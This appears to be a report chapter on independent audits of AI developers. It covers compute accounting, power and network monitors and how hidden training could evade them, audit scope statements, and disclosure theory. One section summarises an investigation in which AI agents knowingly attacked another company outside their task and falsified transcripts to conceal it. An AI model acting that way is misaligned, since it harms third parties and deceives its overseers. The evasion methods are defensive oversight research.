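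Counting chip-hours instead of operations solves part of the problem, because a meter on each server can record whether it was busy. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. Larkfield could complete the run with about 3,200 chips over the full 90 days, or with all 100,000 in just under three days.

But Larkfield could still exaggerate how many chip-hours its declared jobs used. Suppose its engineers trained Model B at 45% utilisation and told the auditor it was 40%. The job would have needed only 111 million chip-hours rather than the declared 125 million. That would leave 14 million for a hidden run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the account would look the same.

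Baker and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this. The first is to assume that every declared job ran as efficiently as it could have:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

If 45% is the best achievable utilisation, Model B accounts for 111 million chip-hours, whatever Larkfield says. But an honest company with inefficient code would also appear to have 14 million chip-hours missing. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best utilisation and helping slower companies to reach it.

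The second method estimates the operations from physical measurements such as power. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be faster than storing the results. They may do more operations than the model needs, so Larkfield could pass off hidden work as repetition. The third method checks whether each chip's pattern of power use over time matches the job Larkfield says it was running. Researchers tested versions of both methods in 2026.

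### What power measurements reveal

An electricity meter is attractive because an auditor can install it outside the developer's software and seal it against tampering. But the energy a chip needs for an operation varies greatly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip. Most of the difference came from how precisely the chip stored each number. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, a common format for AI, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on which numbers the chip multiplied.

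Chips use more energy to multiply some numbers than others, and a cheat can exploit this to hide work. In one experiment, an honest run multiplied numbers that take a lot of energy. A second run did the same amount of declared work with numbers that take little energy, then used the energy saved to do hidden work, so both runs used the same total energy. The hidden work equalled 41% of what the chip could have done at full speed, compared with about 22% for the declared work.

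The researchers also calculated an upper limit on hidden work, assuming that every condition favours the cheat. The table shows how this limit falls as the auditor learns or assumes more. The last column applies the same percentages to East at full speed for 90 days, to give a sense of scale. The researchers measured only individual chips and don't offer a formula for a whole site.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Same share of East over 90 days (operations) |
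|---|---|---|
| Energy used, declared work and its number format | 116% | 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Also reruns the declared work to measure its energy cost | 34% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Also assumes the hidden work resembles the language-model layers tested | 7.1% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Also assumes the chip stayed warm throughout | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. The second depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of measuring that independently is ready for use. Even the last figure would leave room at East for a run more than four times the EU's threshold. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to measure how much computing took place.

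Power use is more promising for detecting what kind of work the chips did. Chips that train a model together usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations of a whole site, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes only two readings a second.

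They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the developer also needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. If that held at larger scales, a run that normally took 6.9 million chip-hours at East would take between 13 and 25 million when hidden. A developer that hid training from the meter this way would therefore leave a bigger gap in its compute account.

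The main limitations are that the site was simulated and that the software detects a rhythm, so other repetitive work can set it off. The software also can't tell declared training from undeclared training. The rhythm would be expected at East, where Larkfield openly trains Model B, but at West it would contradict Larkfield's statement to the auditor that the site only serves customers.

### Measuring one chip at a time

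Sensors on individual chips can provide more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier researchers had taught software to recognise training, which worked well, but detection fell as low as 43% when someone disguised the training in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson instead taught software to recognise the permitted work and flag anything else.

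The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 recorded periods used to set the alarm's sensitivity, the software completely missed one of the disguised runs and raised no alarms on honest work. It still detected undisguised training, so an auditor who tested it only on that would have thought it was working. The auditor therefore has to control what the chip does during the recording. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and didn't test whether the software catches a developer who studies it and then adjusts the disguise.

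One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be a problem at a large site, since probes on all 100,000 of East's chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. But the auditor doesn't need to watch every chip. If a hidden run used 3,200 of them, 100 randomly placed probes would have about a 96% chance of covering at least one of those chips, and would raise about 11 false alarms an hour. Larkfield mustn't know which chips have probes, or it could run the hidden job on the others. To hide the probes, the auditor could put identical cases on every server and a working probe in only a few.

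### Checking what a job computed

Even a complete account of chip-hours relies on the labels Larkfield gives its jobs. An auditor can test a label by rerunning part of the job. For Model B, the auditor could choose a checkpoint at random, repeat the next stretch of training on a trusted computer, and check whether the result roughly matches Larkfield's next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of Model B's training at the same efficiency would keep 1,000 chips busy for about 52 days, so repeating 0.1%, which would take about five days, is more realistic. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate checkpoints for training that never happened, and that catching this takes further tests. The two sides also need a computer they both trust, because Larkfield won't want its training data to leave its control.

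Cryptography could in theory replace the rerun with a proof that anyone can check without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving what the model answered, and that the work is still at the prototype stage. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that can prove a training step in under a second, but for a network with 10 million weights, and Model B has 100,000 times as many. Such proofs also generally reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret.

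*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that aims to show that a developer didn't use certain data, whereas most statistical checks can show only that it did. The method would help an auditor check whether Larkfield kept hacking manuals out of Model B's training data. But neither this method nor the statistical checks would reveal a separate computing job that Larkfield never mentioned.

Chips that sign records of their own work could reveal such a job if they recorded everything and nobody could delete any of the records. This is much more demanding than attesting to one audited model, since a single unrecorded job would defeat the purpose. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies in 2024, and manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold.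 Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Watching the network

A data centre has far fewer cables to the outside world than chips, so an auditor could monitor the cables instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose:

1. The device sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world.
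2. It calculates a hash of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The developer keeps the data.
3. It rewrites technical details such as the timing of messages, which the developer could otherwise use as a secret code.
4. The auditor later picks some hashes at random. The developer has to produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that its declared models generated it.

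The auditor needs few checks, however much data the site handles. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of its records, an auditor who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

The device exists only as a design, although the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard for Larkfield to get a hidden model or its answers out of East, but would not stop Larkfield from training one there. Someone would also have to guard the site against unmonitored cables and people carrying out disks. A determined cheat might hide information in the small differences that appear when someone reruns a model.

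Monitoring the traffic between chips would reveal more, because training requires them to exchange huge amounts of data. But Baker and colleagues say that tapping all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some equipment. A simpler option is to limit that traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would suit a site like West but wouldn't work at East, where Larkfield has a legitimate reason to connect all its chips.

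### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas into six largely independent layers of checks, so anyone who defeats one still faces the others. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network monitoring, and physical sensors combined with reruns. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. In 2025 they expected states could get around the technical layers until researchers had made much more progress. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the methods they reviewed would need years of development, but that inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately.

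Both papers are mainly about agreements between rival governments. An auditor inspecting a company usually faces a less capable opponent, so a method that a state could defeat may still work on Larkfield. To deceive the auditor, Larkfield would have to fake job logs, power records and cloud bills so that they matched, and ask its engineers to keep quiet.

The engineers may be the most useful source. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta named 529 for Llama 3. A secret run would probably need fewer people, but someone has to schedule the jobs and repair the servers. Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing.

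### What outsiders can see without permission

All the checks so far require someone to let the auditor in. The research group Epoch AI learns a surprising amount about data centres without asking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. From the number and size of the cooling fans, it estimates how much power the computers use:

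computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / an allowance for other sources of heat

It then divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by other equipment, to estimate the number of chips. Permits for diesel generators help check this estimate, because companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site.

Epoch AI concluded that one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating in June 2025, partly because coloured smears in a satellite image suggested that the cooling fans were turning. For another building, the clues included cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site now has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. Its computing power is 7% of that of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's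 *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI is open about the errors in its power estimates, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For East, even with the right type of chip, that would mean an estimate between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips. Such an estimate would confirm that East is a large site but couldn't reveal a 5% gap in its compute account. Epoch AI once calculated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin used an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no visible fans. The method is public, but the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the published description lacks detail on how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to reproduce.

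As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small. A hidden run that needed 3,200 chips for 90 days would use only about 5 megawatts if each chip and its supporting equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts. Larkfield could fit that into a building nobody would notice in satellite images.

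Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI says cloud companies and AI developers often keep their rental arrangements secret, so it sometimes doesn't know which company uses a site or how much of it. Larkfield's auditor could use the public list to ask about large sites that Larkfield failed to declare, but would need contracts and bills to find rented space in someone else's building.

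### Are sites easier to verify than software?

People often assume that data centres are easier to verify than models because they are large, expensive and hard to move. The table compares the two on the points that matter most to an auditor.

| | Physical site | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed, and usually visible from above | Anywhere with enough chips, often in several places at once |
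| Copying | A second site costs billions of dollars | A second copy takes minutes and costs little |
| Speed of change | Months or years for the building, seconds for the work inside | Minutes |
| Countability | Inspectors can count racks and chips | No natural unit, since one model may have hundreds of checkpoints and versions |
| What an inspector learns by looking | How much computing is possible, but not its purpose | Very little from the weights, but a lot from testing the model |
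| Harm from disclosure | Could help thieves or saboteurs, and expose other customers | A thief could keep and use stolen weights forever |

The assumption is right about a site's existence and size. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres take up to two years to build, so an auditor who checks the list of large sites every few months is unlikely to miss a new one. Checking every few months would not work for models. The harm from disclosing a site is also usually easier to repair than the harm from stolen weights, because a company can change its locks and move its guards.

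Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is being used for by looking at its chips. The same chips can train a permitted model in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon, and they look identical both times. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more "dual-use" than nuclear material, meaning that it serves harmless and harmful purposes equally well. Secret uranium work can also leave particles that inspectors can find, but a chip that has finished a job and cleared its memory holds no trace of it. The evidence has to come from records kept while the job was running.

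Inspecting buildings may also become less useful. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. They prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, partly because only a few companies make them. Governments would have to do this, since Larkfield's auditor can't track chips that Larkfield never bought.

Some dangerous activities need little computing power. Larkfield could remove Model A's refusals with a small amount of extra training, far too little to appear in East's account. It might run a copy of Model C on a single eight-chip server, which is 0.008% of the site. To check whether every model has working monitors, an auditor must therefore rely mainly on software evidence.

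The compute account is much more useful for checking a claim by Larkfield that it isn't secretly training a second model as large as Model B. Training one would take about 125 million chip-hours, more than half of what East can provide in 90 days. Larkfield would struggle to hide that from anyone who had counted the chips and read the bills.

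## Reporting what was not examined

An auditor who has counted East's chips and read the cloud company's bills has a fairly good idea of what the audit could have missed, but people who rely on the report know only what the auditor tells them. California's AB 1405 will require auditors to state their scope and limitations, but an auditor could try to comply with a line about "access constraints" that is too vague to help readers.

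### What a scope statement should contain

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure, so that readers can find the scope, level of assurance and reasoning in each one. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", which would record, among other things, how much access the auditor had. Readers also need to know who chose what the auditor examined, what the developer refused or redacted, and when the findings expire.

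Here is a possible statement for an audit of Larkfield's claim about monitoring, using its list of 40 variants.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "No model in this company is used without monitoring." A model counts as monitored if software checks its activity and can alert a person within an hour. |
| Dates | The auditor worked from 4 January to 12 February 2027 and examined activity from the previous three months. |
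| Examined | 19 variants, plus the computing logs and chip count at East. |
| Who chose | The auditor drew 20 variants at random after Larkfield had handed over its list. Larkfield chose the six engineers whom the auditor interviewed. |
| Left out as irrelevant | Whether the models are dangerous. |
| Left out for lack of time | Whether the monitors recognise unusual kinds of misbehaviour. |
| Refused by Larkfield | The twentieth variant, a version of Model A sold to a bank. Larkfield cited the bank's confidentiality. The auditor offered to look only at the monitor's settings, at the bank's office, and Larkfield declined. |
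| Refused by others | Entry to West. The auditor relied on the cloud company's bills. |
| Redacted | Two passages. One gave the number of training exercises for Model C and doesn't affect the conclusion. The other gave the time each alert took to reach staff. The auditor relied on it, so public readers can't fully check the conclusion. |
| Conclusion | All 19 variants had working monitors. The auditor gives no conclusion on the claim as a whole. |
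| Lapses | On 12 May 2027, or earlier if Larkfield changes its monitoring software, adds a model or starts using another site. |

The bank's version has to stay in the count. An auditor who replaced it and reported 20 sound variants out of 20 would hide the most important fact in the table, which is that the bank's version was not examined. If four other variants had no monitoring, a random 19 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. But if the bank's version is the only unmonitored one, the 19 clean results provide no evidence about it.

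The entry on redactions gives the effect of each one because a count alone would be almost useless. Larkfield could remove 20 pages of technical detail without weakening the conclusion, but removing one crucial line could leave the conclusion unsupported.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version. The scope statement should be identical in both. Larkfield should be able to correct a wrong date in the statement, but if Larkfield could redact the entry about the bank, the public could not tell that anything was missing. The contract should therefore rule out redactions to the statement before the work begins.

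### How financial auditors treat missing evidence

Financial auditors have standard wording for this problem. Under International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, an auditor can't give a clean opinion if the accounts contain a material error, or if the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to rule one out. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. The form of the opinion depends on whether the effects are "pervasive", which broadly means they spread through the accounts, affect a substantial part of them, or are fundamental to understanding them.

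| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a retailer has assets of £100 million and hires its auditor too late to watch the annual stock count at a warehouse holding £8 million of goods. If the auditor can't check the stock in another way, it will probably conclude that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If a fire had destroyed most of the retailer's sales records, the auditor would probably disclaim, meaning it would give no opinion on the accounts.

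ISA 705 sets a stricter procedure when managers cause the gap. The auditor must ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally has to tell the board and find out whether other evidence would be enough. If it wouldn't, and the gap's possible effects are material and pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A companion standard, ISA 210, generally forbids auditors to accept a job if managers have imposed a limit that would lead to a disclaimer.

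Much of this would work for AI audits. Larkfield's auditor followed the same steps by proposing a visit to the bank before recording a refusal. The difference between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer is also useful. If Larkfield had claimed only that it monitors Model A, the auditor could have confirmed this "except for" the bank's version. But Larkfield's claim covers every model, so a single exception would make it false. With one sampled variant and a whole site missing, a disclaimer is right.

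The main obstacle is that AI audits have no equivalent of a full set of accounts. A retailer can't leave its warehouse out of its accounts and ask for a clean opinion, because accounting rules determine what the accounts must include. But Larkfield and its auditor can agree that the auditor will examine only Model A. The auditor would then have all the evidence required by the contract and no scope limitation to report, although readers would know less than they do from the disclaimer above. Until a law or standard defines a full scope for AI companies, auditors should list what the contract excluded as prominently as what the company refused to let them examine.

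One accounting rule seems too strict for AI audits. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might mistake the part for the whole. Readers could make the same mistake with the finding about Larkfield's 19 variants, but it is worth publishing alongside the disclaimer because there are so few other sources of information about AI companies.

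### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a good example of a narrow investigation with clearly stated limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings about the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

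| Question | What the investigators concluded | What limited the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | OpenAI redacted some context on how it trained and used the research model |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Tasks from a hacking benchmark, with a rule against unintended methods | Whether training had taught agents to follow each other's requests was out of scope |
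| What did they do, and in what order? | A detailed timeline | The investigators had to reconstruct the time of most actions |
| What was their reasoning? | They knew the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the group | AI summaries may have been too charitable |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | Subtler falsification might have escaped notice |
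| Did they collaborate? | Yes, about 1,200 shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack | Some messages went through other channels |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat | The investigators couldn't run the research model on other tasks |

On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample was a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part, because the search favoured those that did. The evidence was much better on the third visit, when the investigators had a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were also in the first set.

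The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the activity, because many had small gaps. This check is worth copying because it gives the auditor's own estimate of how complete the records are, in place of the company's assurance.

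Other limits were harder to overcome. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, having complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff, and searching the training data. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and had most of the transcripts. They could use Sol but not the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own research staff. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training.

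AI agents running on Sol did much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. Sol was itself under investigation, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They found no specific case of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

OpenAI could redact material, but not the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. They also stated at the top that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI therefore couldn't remove the basis for a finding without readers knowing, though readers still have to trust the investigators'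 judgement of what was important.

The investigators could therefore say with good support what most of the agents did that week, and with somewhat less certainty why. They could not determine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is a good precedent for describing an investigation's limits, but a company that copied the seven questions would leave out most of what a regulator needs to know to decide whether the problem is fixed.

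### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR had much broader access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

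In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of its access to Anthropic. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of agreed subjects, excluding particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

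METR then gave Anthropic a private report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

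METR could still publish its main conclusions:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.
- AI probably caused most of the acceleration.
- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

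The public can check some of these conclusions more fully than others. The first is supported by a published estimate that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the index favours tasks with checkable answers and includes internal models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump.

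For the second conclusion, readers get a summary of interviews and surveys, which METR found hard to interpret. They have the least evidence for the third, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a second reader under the same confidentiality terms. A second reading would be especially useful because, as METR acknowledged,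 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

A reviewer who sees both the public and private versions of a document can at least warn readers when the public one is misleading. METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had also received redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

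A public report may omit much of its evidence even if it contains no redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. An auditor should report how much of the evidence is missing from the public version, whether or not anyone formally redacted it.

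### What readers can infer from a refusal

Some people treat a refusal as a confession, while others ignore it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, separately explain why silence can be a bad sign. Their argument assumes that a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it but can't lie about it.

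Suppose many AI developers each have a monitoring system whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each wants outsiders to think as highly of its system as possible. If outsiders assume that a developer that publishes no audit has an average system, they will rate that system 50. Every developer above 50 then does better by publishing an audit. Once those developers have published, the remaining systems lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so every developer above 25 has a reason to publish. This continues until only the developers with the very worst systems publish nothing, and outsiders can safely assume that any developer without a published audit is one of them.

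Boyan Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). If an audit's fees, staff time and exposed secrets are as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, the developer will publish only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score readers assume when a developer publishes nothing.

| Round of reasoning | Score for silence, free audit | Who publishes | Score for silence, audit costs 10 | Who publishes |
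|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
| Where it ends | 0 | Everyone above 0 | 10 | Above 20 |

The process ends at the quality t where a developer gains nothing by switching between publishing and silence. Silent developers then lie between 0 and t and average t/2, so

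t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

Developers that score below 20 stay silent, and readers assume they score 10, which is correct on average. These developers are all well below the overall average, but one with a score of 19 has a much better system than one with a score of 1. It stays silent because an audit isn't worth the cost. For any audit cost c up to 50, the score below which developers stay silent is 2c. At a cost of 30, every developer below 60 stays silent, so silence is much weaker evidence of a bad system.

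### Why the argument often fails

AI companies disclose much less than the simplest version of this argument predicts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. The first two are valuable trade secrets, so companies may be withholding some information because disclosing it would help their competitors.

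Readers may also fail to draw the inference. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the argument in laboratory games for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who didn't receive a disclosure were too generous in guessing what the other player was hiding, so hiding bad news was worthwhile. Readers who do draw the inference must also be willing to act on it. If a developer's customers don't care about monitoring, the developer won't lose their business over a low score.

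The argument also works only if a company's audiences agree on what counts as good news. A company might want investors to think that its research is accelerating and regulators to think that it isn't. If it says nothing about its research speed, neither group can tell which audience it had in mind. This is one reason not to treat Anthropic's redactions as a sign of bad news. A stronger reason is that METR had seen most of the evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions, so the redactions mainly limited how well readers could check those conclusions.

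### Security grounds and silent withdrawal

Security creates a different difficulty, because some companies that would like to open a system really can't. Ronald Dye studied a similar problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where investors don't know whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose audits are free, but government secrecy orders stop a share p of developers from publishing, whatever their quality, and readers can't tell which developers have orders. The silent group then contains blocked developers, who average 50, and free developers below some threshold x. At the threshold, a developer's quality equals the average of the whole silent group:

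x = [50p + (1 − p)(x/100)(x/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(x/100)], which gives x = 100√p / (1 + √p)

If orders block 20% of developers, x is about 31. About 45% of the silent developers have a genuine order, and the rest have no order and are staying silent to hide weak systems. A reader who either assumed the worst of every silent developer or accepted every claim of secrecy would misjudge about half of them.

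An auditor can make a refusal more informative by offering a way around the stated reason. Suppose readers initially think there is a 20% chance that the bank's version of Model A has no monitoring. If so, Larkfield would refuse access 90% of the time. If the version does have monitoring, Larkfield might still refuse 60% of the time to protect the bank's secrets. After a refusal, the chance that monitoring is missing rises only to

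(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

Now suppose the auditor offers to go to the bank's office and look only at the monitor's settings. A developer with working monitoring might refuse this offer only 10% of the time. If one with something to hide still refuses 90% of the time, a refusal raises the chance that the developer has something to hide to about 69%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the scope statement should include both Larkfield's reason and the auditor's offer.

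The same reasoning suggests a mild response to OpenAI's refusal to let investigators query its research model. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers, and shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is an obvious safety measure. The refusal would be more suspicious if OpenAI had kept using the model itself, or if it refused a later request to run supervised tests in isolation.

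Silent withdrawal is worse for readers than an open refusal, because they don't know it happened. METR's pilot with four companies allowed it, and readers could learn even less from METR's earliest work. As *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, METR did its early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose what it found. METR's silence about a model was therefore no evidence either way.

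Dye's model gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose half of all developers have never been audited, for reasons unrelated to quality, and the other half have an audit report that they can publish or withhold. If readers can't tell which developers are withholding a report and which were never audited, the formula gives a threshold of about 41. Developers who scored below that can withhold their reports, and readers will assume they scored about 41, not far below the overall average of 50.

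A public register of audits would make it much harder for a developer to withdraw from an audit or withhold its results unnoticed. Before starting work, the auditor would record the developer's name, the claim being examined and the expected publication date, and would add an entry if the developer withdrew. If an audit was due in February and nothing had appeared by June, customers could at least ask why. Some developers might refuse to start an audit under these conditions, so a register would work best where a law already requires the audit.
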